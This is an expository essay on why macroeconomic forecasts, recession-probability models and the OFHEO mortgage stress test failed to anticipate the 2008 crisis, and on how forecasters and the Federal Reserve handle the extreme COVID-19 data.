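The last quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2009 account for about 87% of the total squared error in the table, so ranking forecasters by RMSE over this period mostly means comparing their forecasts for those two quarters. McCracken (2009), in *How Accurate Are Forecasts in a Recession?*, found that the accuracy of the survey's GDP and unemployment forecasts tends to rise and fall together, with a correlation of roughly 80%, so adding unemployment to the comparison helps less than adding an independent measure would.

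Official data gave forecasters little warning. The BEA's *GDP and the Economy* report on the third quarter of 2008 put growth at −0.3%, down from 2.8% in the second quarter. This was the first decline in GDP in the figures available at the time, and the recession was by then more than nine months old. Later revisions also showed a fall in the first quarter of 2008.

Stekler and Talwar (2011), in *Economic Forecasting in the Great Recession*, followed the monthly *Wall Street Journal* survey of 50 to 60 business economists. Between March and May 2008, 40% to 50% of them predicted negative growth in the first or second quarter. From June to September, just before the collapse, a much smaller share did. In October nearly all of them predicted a recession, but at first they grossly underestimated its depth.

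Stekler and Talwar also checked the Federal Reserve staff's outlook, using the summaries in the minutes of policy meetings. In January 2008 the staff expected a weak first half and a stronger second half. In March they expected output to fall in the first half and grow slowly in the second, with above-normal growth in 2009. They did not forecast a decline lasting through the middle of 2009 until the meeting of October 28–29. The staff had more economists and more information than most private firms, but they did not recognise the severity of the recession any earlier.

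Forecasters also underestimated the strength of the rebound. In August 2009, SPF respondents expected growth of 2.2% in the last quarter of the year, according to Haver Analytics' *Forecasters Expect Return Of Positive GDP Growth This Quarter, Slow Thereafter* (2009), but the third official estimate was about 5.5%. The Atlanta Fed (2008) had noted that forecasters were also too pessimistic at the end of the 2001 recession.

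Stekler and Talwar offer several explanations for the failure in 2008. Forecasters may have expected a mild recession like that of 2001, or no recession, as after the stock market crash of 1987. They may have trusted interest-rate cuts and tax rebates to work, or been reluctant to predict a recession before it was obvious. This reluctance would fit the SPF's longer record. *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms* notes that the average forecast for growth three quarters ahead was never negative from 1970 to 2016.

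### The missing channel

Commercial caution can't explain why the models failed too. A standard DSGE model of the time, published by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters in 2007, used seven series: output, consumption, investment, wages, hours worked, inflation and the federal funds rate. The funds rate was the only financial price among them. In simplified form, the model's condition for investment is

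$$E_t[R^k_{t+1}] - R_t = b_t ,$$

where $R^k$ is the return on capital such as factories and machines, $R$ is the riskless interest rate and $b_t$ is a random disturbance. The gap between the two returns is the extra cost of financing a risky investment. Nothing else in the model affects that gap. Banks can't run short of capital, and a company that loses half its value can still borrow on the same terms.

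Economists can still fit this model to the data after a crisis, as Del Negro and Schorfheide (2012) did in *DSGE Model-Based Forecasting* with data up to 2011. They attributed most of the fall in output to $b_t$ and to a disturbance in the efficiency with which savings become new capital, both of which are rough substitutes for financial trouble. But they could infer these disturbances only from their effects on variables such as output and investment. The model contained no credit data that would have revealed the disturbances earlier, and it assumed they would fade over time.

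A small VAR has the same weakness if its variables leave out credit. Litterman's six variables included the money supply and a short-term interest rate, but no measure of the gap between the interest rates that risky and safe borrowers paid. Adding such a measure in the 1990s would probably have improved the model's score very little, because a predictor that barely moves adds little accuracy.

### Adding credit to the model

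The repaired model keeps the rest of the equations and makes the cost of finance depend on the borrower's condition:

$$E_t[R^k_{t+1}] - R_t = b_t + \zeta\,(q_t + k_t - n_t) + \sigma_t .$$

Here $q_t$ is the price of capital, $k_t$ is its quantity and $n_t$ is the borrowers' own wealth, all in logarithms and relative to their normal levels. The term in brackets measures borrowers' assets relative to their own wealth. The coefficient $\zeta$ sets how strongly lenders respond to it, and $\sigma_t$ stands for changes in how risky borrowers' projects are. Economists call such obstacles to lending financial frictions.

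If a firm has assets of 100, half of them financed by debt, and the assets lose a tenth of their value, its own wealth falls from 50 to 40 and its ratio of assets to wealth rises from 2 to 2.25. With $\zeta$ at 0.05, the firm's quarterly cost of finance rises by about 0.6 percentage points. It then invests less, which lowers the price of capital further and reduces every borrower's wealth again.

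Del Negro and Schorfheide also gave this version data on the gap between yields on Baa-rated corporate bonds, which carry moderate risk, and ten-year Treasury bonds. They ran the models on the data vintages available on three dates and compared the forecasts with the Blue Chip consensus, an average of private forecasts. Their growth rates are quarterly, so 0.5% corresponds to about 2% a year.

On October 10, 2007, the Blue Chip consensus forecast was growth of at least 0.5% a quarter. The standard model's average forecast for early 2008 was barely above zero, and the version with frictions was slightly more pessimistic. Both models predicted the initial slowdown better than the consensus did, but both missed the later collapse. The published accounts disagree about how strong the warning was. Del Negro and Schorfheide report that the versions with frictions put the probability of negative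 growth at 50% or more in each quarter. In a summary, Del Negro, Herbst and Schorfheide say only that the probability was above 25% in the version with the latest financial data.

By July 10, 2008, the consensus and the standard model both predicted a weak year followed by a rebound in 2009. The version with frictions predicted roughly zero growth in the fourth quarter and no strong rebound. Output fell by 1.7% that quarter, just outside this version's 90% forecast range.

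The forecasts differed most clearly on January 10, 2009, after the fourth quarter had ended but before its GDP figure came out. The standard model estimated that quarter's growth at 0.5%. With bond spreads only up to September, the version with frictions estimated zero growth. Lehman had failed too late in the third quarter to raise that quarter's average spread much. Once the economists added the fourth quarter's spread and federal funds rate, the estimate fell to about the Blue Chip consensus.

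Frictions alone removed only 0.5 points of a 2.2-point error, and the rest of the improvement required data from the crisis. The model estimated lost output from a rise in spreads that was already visible, but it did not forecast Lehman's failure. A central bank would still have found the estimate useful in January 2009, when it needed to know how long the damage would last.

In *Inflation in the Great Recession and New Keynesian Models*, Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide (2014) tested the forecasts over that longer horizon. They fitted the model to data up to the third quarter of 2008 and added only the next quarter's spread and federal funds rate. The model's forecast for the level of output in the third quarter of 2012 was very close to the actual level.

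The DSGE model's inflation forecast was also reasonable, at about 1% a year. A Phillips curve based on past inflation predicted deflation of about 2% a year, even when the economists gave it the actual path of unemployment. In the DSGE model, firms set prices according to the costs they expect over many quarters, so a deep but temporary slump reduces inflation only modestly. The forecast came out well even though the model greatly overestimated those costs after 2008, and they are an important cause of inflation.

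### The same models in ordinary years

*Dynamic Prediction Pools* (Del Negro, Hasegawa and Schorfheide, 2013) compared the two versions from 1992 to 2011 on density forecasts of average growth and inflation over the next year. It used the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability density a model gave to the actual outcome, summed over all the forecasts. Higher scores are better. If one model gives an outcome a hundredth of the density that the other does, it scores 4.6 points lower on that forecast.

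The model without frictions was more accurate in calm periods such as the mid and late 1990s. The version with frictions did better in the early 2000s, after technology shares fell, and far better in 2008–09. Over the whole period, the version with frictions scored −259.6 and the one without scored −306.3. The 47-point gap is equivalent to about ten forecasts in which the weaker model gave the actual outcome a hundredth of the probability that the other did. The economists note that the crisis dominates their short sample, so the totals are weak evidence about which model is better in an ordinary decade.

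This pattern partly explains why central banks used the wrong model in 2008. The standard model, without frictions, had forecast better for much of the preceding period, though its lead in calm years was much smaller than its shortfall in turbulent ones. An economist who chose by average score up to 2006 would have had some reason to prefer it, but less reason to ignore the model with frictions altogether, because that model had already proved useful in the early 2000s.

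A forecast that gave both models equal weight scored −260.4, less than a point below the version with frictions. The gap is small partly because averaging limits how far the score can fall. If the better model gives an outcome the density $p$, the average of the two gives it at least $p/2$, so the average's log score is at most 0.69 points lower on any forecast, whereas a bad model used alone can score lower by any amount. A method that shifted weight according to recent accuracy did slightly better, at −258.5. Its average weight on the version with frictions rose from 0.4 to almost 0.8 between early 2008 and early 2009, and the rise began before Lehman failed.

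### Did the repair fit the last crisis?

Litterman complained that adding energy equations to a model after the oil shocks makes the model look good through hindsight. The same complaint applies to adding credit after a credit crisis, and the next recession may have a different cause.

Del Negro, Giannoni and Schorfheide reply that every ingredient of their model was public before 2008. Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist had published the credit mechanism in 1999, and Lawrence Christiano, Roberto Motto and Massimo Rostagno had put it into a larger DSGE model by 2003. Del Negro and his co-authors left out mechanisms that others developed in response to the crisis, and they estimated the coefficients on data from before the worst quarter. Their 2014 study used revised figures, but earlier tests used the data available at the time and gave very similar forecasts.

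This answers the charge that they built the mechanism or tuned its coefficients to match the crisis, but the choice of model still benefits from hindsight. Economists had published many extensions of the standard model by 2007, and this one attracted attention because a financial crisis followed. As far as Del Negro and his co-authors know, nobody was using it to forecast at the time. The tests show that a forecaster who had adopted the model in 2007 would have done well in 2009, but not that anyone would have known to adopt it.

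The credit mechanism also helped in the early 2000s, so this test is not the only evidence for including it. But the mechanism gives no information about a shock that starts outside the financial system until that shock raises borrowing costs.

### Predicting whether a recession will occur

Some economists estimate only the probability that the economy will be in recession in a given month, not the size of the decline. Their preferred predictor is the term spread, or slope of the yield curve, which is the yield on long-term government bonds minus the yield on short-term ones. The long yield roughly equals the average short-term rate that investors expect over the life of the bond, plus a premium for holding it. For example, if the short rate is 5%, investors expect it to average 3.5% over ten years and the premium is one percentage point, then the long yield is 4.5% and the spread is −0.5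 percentage points.

A negative spread, or inverted yield curve, usually means that monetary policy is tight and that investors expect the central bank to cut rates. Both often precede a recession. *Real-time Prediction of the Great Recession and the Covid-19 Recession* (Chung, 2023) cites earlier work that found an inversion before each of seven recessions and one false signal in fifty years.

The usual way to turn a spread into a probability $p$ is a logit model:

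$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta x .$$

With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both at −1, a spread of 2 gives a recession probability of 5%, and a spread of −0.5 gives 38%. A forecaster who wants a yes-or-no answer must choose a threshold. The second case counts as a warning at a threshold of 33%, which some researchers use, but not at 50%.

Chung tested five logit models on 25 predictors, including the term spread, share prices, employment and housing investment. The test ran for 180 months, from November 2006 to October 2021, and used the data as they stood each month. The NBER's recession dates were added only after the committee announced them, and it announced the December 2007 peak twelve months afterwards. The sample contained fewer than four recession months per predictor, while a common rule of thumb is at least ten. Three of the models therefore limited the size of their coefficients. One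 of them, ridge, pulls every coefficient towards zero, and another, the LASSO, sets the weaker ones to exactly zero.

The ridge model, forecasting one month ahead, identified 17 of the 18 months of the 2007–09 recession and neither of the two months of the 2020 recession. Chung concludes that the 2007–09 recession was largely predictable and that the 2020 recession was not predictable at all. The LASSO kept the term spread in every forecast at every horizon. In forecasts twelve months ahead, the only other variable it kept was housing investment, and only occasionally. The candidate variables included monthly changes in the corporate bond spread that helped the DSGE model, but the LASSO dropped them. Signs of tight monetary policy were more useful twelve months ahead than signs of distress among lenders.

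The term spread also turned negative before the 2020 recession. That could be counted as a success for the yield curve alone, although bond investors had not foreseen a virus. Chung's models missed the recession because they had reduced the weight on the spread by then. A single hit or miss proves little about a predictor, and recession models gave false signals after 2022.

### Thresholds and false alarms

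Whether the 2007–09 recession was predictable depends on how early the forecast must come and how many false alarms a forecaster will accept. Chung's reported rates imply the following counts, out of 20 recession months and 160 other months.

| Model and horizon | Recession months identified | False alarms | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, 1 month | 17 | 10 | 63% |
| Ridge, 3 months | 16 | 15 | 52% |
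| Ridge, 6 months | 15 | 18 | 45% |
| Ridge, 12 months | 11 | 21 | 34% |
| LASSO, 12 months | 13 | 24 | 35% |

The one-month-ahead result is good, but forecasting that a recession will continue next month is much easier than forecasting its start, and both count equally in the total. The 17 correct months also belong to a single recession, so they amount to far fewer than 17 independent successes. A model that recognised a recession already under way would still have been useful in 2008, when the official announcement came a year after the recession began.

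When forecasting twelve months ahead, about two in three of the LASSO's alarms were false. It classified 149 of the 180 months correctly, while a forecaster who never predicted a recession would have been right in 160. The model is worth using only if missing a recession month is more than about 1.85 times as bad as a false alarm. Most central bankers would probably agree that it is, and Chung's own method treats a miss as several times worse. The simple count also penalizes early warnings, because an alarm for December 2007 counts as false although the recession began the following month.

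Chung set the models' thresholds using earlier data, and a different threshold would change every count in the table. One measure that doesn't depend on the threshold is how often a model gives a randomly chosen recession month a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-recession month. Guessing would achieve 50%. The ridge model achieved 93% one month ahead, 91% six months ahead and 82% twelve months ahead. A forecaster who acts on its warnings still has to choose a threshold and accept the resulting false alarms.

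Late NBER announcements might have caused some of these alarms, since the models kept treating the economy as in recession for 15 months after June 2009. Chung repeated the test without updating the coefficients during such delays. The ridge model still gave ten false alarms when forecasting one month ahead, and its false alarms at twelve months ahead fell only from 21 to 20.

### An early machine-learning test

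Rickard Nyman and Paul Ormerod made a stronger claim about early warning in *Predicting Economic Recessions Using Machine Learning Algorithms*. They gave a random forest four predictors: the three-month Treasury bill rate, the ten-year bond yield, the change in share prices and the ratio of private debt to GDP. They fitted it to data from 1970 to early 1990, then forecast one, three and six quarters ahead, refitting it every quarter until 2016. They kept the software's default settings to avoid tuning the method to the results.

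One quarter ahead, the forest was less accurate than the SPF. Three quarters ahead, it explained about 15% of the variation in growth, compared with about 1% for the SPF. Six quarters ahead, using data from 2007, it predicted a serious recession in 2009, a result Nyman and Ormerod call striking.

| Quarter | Forest's forecast six quarters earlier | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 Q3 | 2.1 | −0.5 |
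| 2008 Q4 | 2.1 | −6.3 |
| 2009 Q1 | −2.6 | −5.5 |
| 2009 Q2 | −3.6 | −0.7 |
| 2009 Q3 | −1.9 | 2.2 |
| 2009 Q4 | 0.3 | 5.5 |

The forecast placed the recession too late, predicting normal growth in the worst quarter and continued contraction after the recovery had begun. Over the eight quarters of 2008 and 2009, its RMSE was 4.2 points, compared with 4.7 for a constant forecast of 2.5% growth. RMSE is a severe test of a warning issued eighteen months in advance, because a forecast that places a downturn one quarter too late scores almost as badly as one that predicts no downturn. A bank deciding in 2007 whether to hold more capital would have cared less about the exact quarter.

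Nyman and Ormerod also report that the forest never predicted a recession when none occurred. However, it predicted only slowdowns in 1990–91 and 2001, so it forecast just one of the three recessions in 26 years. The lack of false alarms is less impressive because the model predicted a recession only once. The choice of predictors, like the credit channel in DSGE models, may also reflect hindsight. Nyman and Ormerod chose them on theoretical grounds, without first checking how well they correlated with growth, but they did so after a crisis had shown how much private debt could matter.

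## The mortgage stress test used on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008

Unlike a test of a forecasting model on a past crisis, a supervisory stress test starts with a hypothetical bad scenario, such as a fall in house prices. The regulator uses a forecasting model to estimate the losses in that scenario, then checks whether a company's capital (what it owns minus what it owes) would cover them. Economists can test that model on past data like any other. A stress test can therefore fail because the scenario is too mild, the model is wrong, or both.

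From 2002 to 2008 the United States used a mortgage stress test to set capital requirements for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. These two companies bought home loans from lenders and either kept them or sold them to investors with a guarantee against default. By June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgages. Congress had created their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), in 1992 and told it to design the test. When the test took effect, the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Jonathan Orszag and Peter Orszag concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met its standard was "effectively zero". In September 2008 the government put both companies into conservatorship, a form of government control, and they eventually needed $187.5 billion from the Treasury. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015)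 rebuilt part of the test to find out why it had given no warning.

### How the test worked

The law required each company to hold enough capital to survive ten years of severe mortgage losses and interest-rate changes, plus another 30% for management and operational risks. OFHEO ran one scenario in which the ten-year Treasury yield fell over the first year and one in which it rose, and used whichever required more capital. The yield could fall to no less than 50% of its average over the previous nine months and rise to no more than 175% of that average. With an average of 5%, the limits were 2.5% and 8.75%.

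The law required OFHEO to find the mortgages with the highest losses on record among those made over at least two consecutive years in neighbouring states that together had at least 5% of the US population. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, of which 14.9% defaulted within ten years. The losses in the stress test had to be "reasonably related" to this benchmark, so OFHEO assumed that house prices nationwide would move as they had from 1984 to 1993 in a census division that included Texas and all the benchmark states except Mississippi.

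A pair of equations then estimated what would happen to each group of loans in each quarter. A borrower could default, prepay (pay off the whole loan early, usually by refinancing or selling) or keep paying. The probabilities of default and prepayment were

$$P_D = \frac{e^{x\beta_D}}{1+e^{x\beta_D}+e^{x\beta_P}}, \qquad P_P = \frac{e^{x\beta_P}}{1+e^{x\beta_D}+e^{x\beta_P}} ,$$

where $x$ describes the loan and $\beta_D$ and $\beta_P$ are the coefficients. The description included the loan's age, whether the borrower was an investor, and the original loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan divided by the value of the house. It also included the probability that the borrower now owed more than the house was worth, a condition called negative equity.

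House prices affected defaults mainly through negative equity. In OFHEO's published coefficients, moving a loan from the lowest category for probability of negative equity (up to 5%) to the highest (above 35%) multiplies the odds of default, relative to continued payment, by about eleven. It also cuts the odds of prepayment by about two thirds, so more loans remain exposed to default.

OFHEO estimated the coefficients from a 10% sample of loans the companies had acquired. Lenders made these loans between 1979 and 1997, and OFHEO tracked them to 1999. It then adjusted the loan-to-value coefficients so the equations reproduced the actual default rates of the benchmark loans.

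The test also had a formula for the loss on each default. Suppose a borrower with a 6% mortgage owes $200,000 on a house worth $250,000. OFHEO assumed that a foreclosed house would sell for 61% of its estimated value, or $152,500 here. Foreclosure costs, the expense of holding and selling the house, and four months of interest owed to investors add about $43,700 to the loss. Ignoring mortgage insurance and discounting, the total loss is about $91,000, or 46% of the debt. If the house loses a fifth of its value before the default, the loss rises to about 61% of the debt, so falling prices increased the loss on each default as well as the number of defaults.

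Finally, OFHEO set the projected losses against the companies' income and discounted the result to the present. It assumed the companies would do no new business for ten years, so it counted only loans already on their books.

### What the test showed before September 2008

Both companies reported more capital than the stress test required in all 24 quarters from mid-2002 to June 2008. Freddie Mac's requirement under the test stayed below 2% of assets from 2003 to 2007. A simpler legal minimum, which did not depend on any scenario, ranged from 3% to 4.5% over the same period, so the stress test was the easier requirement to meet. In March 2008, with house prices well into their decline, the test still showed that both companies had substantially more capital than they needed to survive ten bad years.

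The accounts were not always reliable. OFHEO forced Fannie Mae to correct its accounts, and the corrected figures showed that the company had fallen short of the legal minimum in 2002 and 2003 and had only just met the stress-test requirement in 2003. These accounting errors do not explain why the requirement was still so low in 2008.

### Separating the causes

Frame and colleagues tested the equations separately from the scenario by running them with the house prices and interest rates that actually followed. The two-year default rate on the companies' 30-year fixed-rate mortgages was about 2% at the end of 2007 and reached 2.5% in 2008, but the equations predicted about 0.5% in both years. OFHEO would have greatly underestimated defaults even if it had known how far house prices would fall.

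One reason was that OFHEO never re-estimated the coefficients. When Frame and colleagues refitted the same equations every quarter to the latest seven years of data, the forecast errors after 2006 fell by about half. The clearest change was in the effect of a small down payment. In data from before 2000, a loan for more than 90% of a house's value was about four times as likely to default as one for less than 60%, and by the end of 2008 it was sixteen times as likely.

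The loans themselves had also changed, though less than one might expect. The 10th-percentile credit score on new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. The recorded share of new loans made without full proof of income or assets jumped from almost zero to 10% in 2003, but lenders may just have started reporting it then. Adding credit scores and documentation to the equations did not improve the forecasts much, while adding county unemployment and using county rather than regional house prices helped far more.

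OFHEO's scenario was also too mild. House prices fell 11% from peak to trough, compared with almost 18% nationally after 2006. Prices in the scenario first rose by 2% over ten quarters, so at their lowest they were only about 9% below the starting level. Ignoring repayments, a borrower who owed 90% of a home's value at the start would owe about 99% at that point, compared with 110% after an 18% fall. The delay before prices fell also made the scenario milder, because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

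The table shows how much each change would have affected the estimated capital needed to cover losses on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages. The legal minimum capital for guaranteed loans was 0.45% of the amount outstanding. The middle columns use OFHEO's house-price scenario, and the last column uses the actual path of prices after 2006.

| Equations | First quarter above the minimum | Estimate for 2008 Q3 | First quarter above the minimum, actual prices |
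|---|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's originals | 2008 Q3 | 0.51% | 2007 Q4 |
| Refitted every quarter | 2007 Q4 | 1.70% | around the start of 2007 |
| Refitted, with added variables | 2007 Q2 | 3.70% | 2006 Q3 |

With OFHEO's own equations and scenario, the estimate rose above the minimum only in the quarter when the government took over the companies. Improving the equations brings the warning forward by five quarters, using the more severe prices brings it forward by three, and doing both brings it forward by eight. The outdated and incomplete equations therefore delayed the warning somewhat more than the mild scenario did.

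These dates are approximate. The calculation covers about three quarters of the companies' business. It also leaves out OFHEO's adjustment to the benchmark loans, because Frame and colleagues could not reproduce it for the refitted equations. The results are a better guide to the relative importance of each flaw than to the exact requirement OFHEO would have announced.

Even the best version gave no warning through most of the period. Taken literally, it implies that the companies could have survived with no capital if the same housing bust had come two years earlier. Frame and colleagues find this implausible and attribute it to the assumption that the companies would take on no new business. More than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them, even with better equations and a harsher scenario.

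### What OFHEO could have noticed

OFHEO's equations underpredicted defaults throughout the years the rule was in force. The errors were small until 2006, but a routine comparison of forecasts with outcomes would have revealed the bias. Refitting the equations would have required only recent loan data, not new theory. Of the possible improvements, refitting depends least on hindsight, and it would have given OFHEO about three quarters' notice.

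The longer warning from the added variables is less certain. County unemployment was one of the most useful additions, but earlier studies had not found a strong link between local unemployment and default, so a modeller in 2003 might reasonably have left it out.

OFHEO could also have seen that its scenario began with ten quarters of rising prices. Research published by 2000 had shown that default risk increases in the early years of a loan, so a scenario that began this way was a poor test of a company with many new loans. Policymakers had also debated the assumption of no new business in the 1990s, and in 2002 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, advised OFHEO to keep it. The auditors thought any guess about future lending would be speculative and would complicate an already complex model.

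The depth of the national fall in house prices was much harder to foresee. No comparable decline had occurred since national indices began, and credit rating agencies missed the danger too. Some critics who wanted a tougher test were worried about interest rates instead. A 2006 Cato Institute article called for changes so that the test would accurately measure the companies' interest-rate risk.

OFHEO had legal and political reasons not to change the equations. The law required it to publish the test in enough detail for anyone with the data to run it, and any change had to go through public comment. The companies were powerful lobbyists, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its budget every year. OFHEO's *Risk-based capital*, a set of amendments proposed in June 2006, described the changes as "capital neutral" and left adjustments to the loss equations for later. The published formula also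 let the companies take risks it measured badly without having to hold more capital.

An earlier warning might not have prevented the crisis. To meet a sudden increase in required capital, the companies would have had to sell shares, charge more for guarantees or buy fewer loans. Frame and colleagues note that this could have reduced mortgage lending and made the downturn worse.

### A past episode as the worst case

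The law's definition of a severe loss uses the worst case in the record, which is less cautious than it sounds because a later housing bust can be worse. If the record contains $n$ busts and the next one is an independent draw from the same distribution, each of the $n+1$ busts is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the next one sets a new record is $1/(n+1)$. After four busts, the chance is one in five. It is higher if lending has become riskier since those busts.

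The record was also short, since OFHEO's loan data began in 1979. OFHEO (2002) acknowledged that the benchmark included only loans from a small area of the country. OFHEO applied the regional price path to every loan, so it did not assume that future busts would be regional. But the country as a whole had never been through such a bust, so the data could not show how borrowers and lenders would behave in one.

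The scenario also copied accidental features of the past episode. Prices in the region had continued to rise slowly after 1984, so every company had more than two years to prepare for the fall. OFHEO adjusted the equations to match the benchmark loans, and so assumed that borrowers with a given down payment would respond to falling prices much as they had in the 1980s.

A regulator can choose a scenario worse than anything on record, but it still has to decide how much worse. Frame and colleagues note that the drawbacks of a scenario harsh enough to guarantee the companies' survival might have outweighed its benefits. They therefore treat the mild scenario as one explanation for the companies' failure despite the test, but do not conclude from it alone that the test was badly designed.

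### How the Federal Reserve now uses 2008 and 2020

The Federal Reserve has run regular stress tests on large banks since the financial crisis. Its 2026 scenario includes a fall of about 30% in house prices and an unemployment rate that peaks at 10%, according to Reg Report's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). That fall in house prices is nearly three times as large as the one in OFHEO's test and much larger than the actual fall after 2006.

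The Fed still relies heavily on 2008 to decide how the rest of the economy would behave in its scenario. Its *Macroeconomic Model Guide* (2025) describes equations that link variables such as output and inflation to unemployment. Fed economists fitted most of these equations to data ending in 2019 and checked several against earlier recessions. No version of the equation linking output to unemployment was consistently best in the last three recessions before the pandemic. They chose one that did well in 2007–09 because the scenario is meant to resemble that crisis.

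Data from the pandemic are harder to use in models of loan losses. Unemployment rose sharply in 2020, but government aid and permission to delay payments kept many borrowers from defaulting. *Adjusting loss forecasts for the impacts of government assistance and loan forbearance* found that stress-test models greatly overpredicted losses as a result. If economists add those quarters to the data without correction, a model may show unemployment having little effect on defaults.

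The Federal Reserve's *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025) treats pandemic data differently for each type of loan. For credit cards, the Fed would use data up to June 2023 but let the effect of unemployment differ during the pandemic. Its 2025 credit card model contained no data from 2020 or later because the Fed had last estimated it before then. For corporate loans, the Fed would include the pandemic but rely mainly on the extra yield that investors demand on BBB-rated bonds, because unemployment and GDP gave unstable results once the sample included 2020.

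The Fed would estimate the time between a mortgage default and the sale of the house from loans that went through this process between 2005 and 2019. It would leave out the pandemic, when foreclosure bans made the process much longer, because it thinks such delays are unlikely to happen again. Longer delays mean larger losses, so this exclusion lowers the estimated loss on each mortgage, while the correction for credit cards keeps estimated losses high when unemployment rises. In both cases the Fed assumes that the next crisis will not bring the same government response.

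The Federal Reserve has also proposed publishing full details of its models every year and inviting comment on important changes. Publication lets outsiders find mistakes, but at OFHEO a similar requirement made them harder to correct. Public comment has already delayed changes at the Fed once, when it ran the 2026 test on largely unchanged models because the proposed ones were still out for comment (Federal Reserve, 2026).

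## COVID-19: how a few quarters decide a model's score

Economists who forecast output and employment can use pandemic data as they are, correct them or leave them out, the same choice the Fed's stress testers face. They have to make it when they fit a model and again when they score its forecasts. Handling the data well in fitting does not fix the scoring, because a single quarter of 2020 can still determine how a model with sensible coefficients ranks.

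### The size of the shock

US unemployment rose by 0.7 percentage points in March 2020, about seven times its typical monthly change. In April it rose by another ten points to 14.7%. *How to estimate a VAR after March 2020* (Lenza and Primiceri, 2020) puts the April change at two orders of magnitude above normal. Output fell at an annual rate of 31.7% in the second quarter, according to the early official estimate used in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality* (Siliverstovs, 2021). The third official estimate for the last quarter of 2008 showed a fall of 6.3%, later revised to about 8.5%.

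Financial markets moved much less than production and jobs. *Modeling Macroeconomic Variations after COVID-19* (Ng, 2021) condenses a large set of monthly US series into a few common factors. The main factor, which follows real activity such as production and jobs, was 19 standard deviations from its average in March 2020, compared with four in the 2008 crisis. The usual correction for outliers still left it 13 standard deviations below average. The main financial factor moved only about as far as it had in October 2008, and less than in the stock market crash of October 1987. A model that inferred the economic damage from financial markets would probably have underestimated it.

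### How a few months distort a model

Least squares, the usual way to fit a model, picks the coefficients that make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. It will therefore accept slightly larger errors in hundreds of ordinary months to reduce one enormous error. An invented example shows how far this can go. In an autoregression with one coefficient, $y_t = b\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, the least-squares estimate is

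$$\hat b = \frac{\sum y_{t-1}\,y_t}{\sum y_{t-1}^2} .$$

If 400 ordinary months give a numerator of 200 and a denominator of 400, the estimate is 0.5 and the model predicts that half of any movement will persist. Adding one month in which the variable rebounds to 10 from −30 the month before lowers the numerator by 300 and raises the denominator by 900. The estimate becomes −0.08, so the model now predicts a slight reversal.

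A VAR has many more coefficients, and errors in one feed into forecasts of every variable. Lenza and Primiceri fitted a monthly VAR of US unemployment, employment, consumption and prices to data from December 1988 to May 2020. When they treated March, April and May 2020 like any other months, the estimated effects of a shock grew over time without limit. The data also determine how strongly their Bayesian VAR pulls its coefficients towards simple values. Including the three pandemic months made this pull much weaker, because only unusual coefficients could fit such large movements.

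Their solution is to let the shocks be larger for a while:

$$y_t = c + B_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + B_p y_{t-p} + s_t\,\varepsilon_t .$$

Here $y_t$ is the list of variables, the $B$ terms are the coefficients and $s_t$ multiplies the size of every shock in month $t$. Before March 2020, $s_t$ equals one. For March, April and May, Lenza and Primiceri estimated it from the data and got about 17, 70 and 20. After that it decays towards one:

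$$s_{\text{May}+k} = 1 + (s_{\text{May}} - 1)\,\rho^{\,k} ,$$

where $k$ counts the months since May. With $\rho$ at 0.8, their starting assumption, the multiplier falls from 20 in May to about 5 in December and 2.3 a year later.

Dividing both sides of the equation by $s_t$ turns it back into an ordinary regression that weights each month's squared error by $1/s_t^2$. April 2020, with a multiplier of 70, gets about 1/4,900 of the weight of a normal month. In the invented example, a multiplier of 20 for the rebound month would bring the estimate back to 0.495.

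Models with changing volatility existed before the pandemic, but in them the speed at which volatility can change is estimated from past data. If volatility has never more than tripled from one month to the next, such a model has trouble with a seventyfold increase. Lenza and Primiceri could use a simpler method because everyone knew the month in which the shocks had become larger. They assume that the multiplier is the same for every variable, which they call an approximation. Their VAR contained no financial variables, and Ng's figures suggest that the assumption would be less accurate in a model that did, since financial markets moved no more than in 2008.

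Deleting the three months gave almost the same coefficients as the new method, but the forecasts differed. A VAR fitted to data up to February 2020 assumes that future shocks will be as small as those before the pandemic, so its forecast ranges were narrow, especially for consumption. In 2020, Lenza and Primiceri concluded that ignoring the recent data "vastly underestimates uncertainty". The published version, *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020* (2022), softens this to "may underestimate uncertainty". The evidence in 2020 was thin, since their data ended in May and they could not yet test their assumption about how quickly the shocks would shrink.

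### The case for leaving the months out

*Real-Time Forecasting with a (Standard) Mixed-Frequency VAR During a Pandemic* (2021) describes forecasts that Schorfheide and Song published every month from April 2020 to August 2021. They used a VAR of eleven monthly and quarterly US series that they had built several years earlier, without adapting it to the pandemic or adjusting the results by judgement. They fitted the coefficients to data from 1964 to January 2020, but started each forecast from the latest figures. The pandemic therefore affected where the forecasts began, but not the model's estimate of how the economy moves from one month to the next.

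The model's early forecasts were first too optimistic and then too pessimistic. At the end of April 2020 it predicted that output would fall by 2.8% in the second quarter (not at an annual rate) and that unemployment would average 5.2%. Output fell by 9.4% and unemployment averaged 13.1%. The SPF respondents, who could also use information from the news, came much closer. A month later, with the April data included, the model predicted that output would stay 15% to 20% below its December 2019 level until the end of 2021, and that unemployment would stay above 13%. Instead, output returned to its pre-pandemic level and unemployment fell below 6%. The second forecast was too pessimistic because the model was estimated on data from past recessions, in which large shocks had lasting effects, whereas most of the effects of this shock were temporary.

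Fitting the model to the pandemic months as well made its forecast for output at the end of 2020 worse. The central forecast fell from about 20% below the pre-pandemic level to more than 40% below, and the range around it became much wider.

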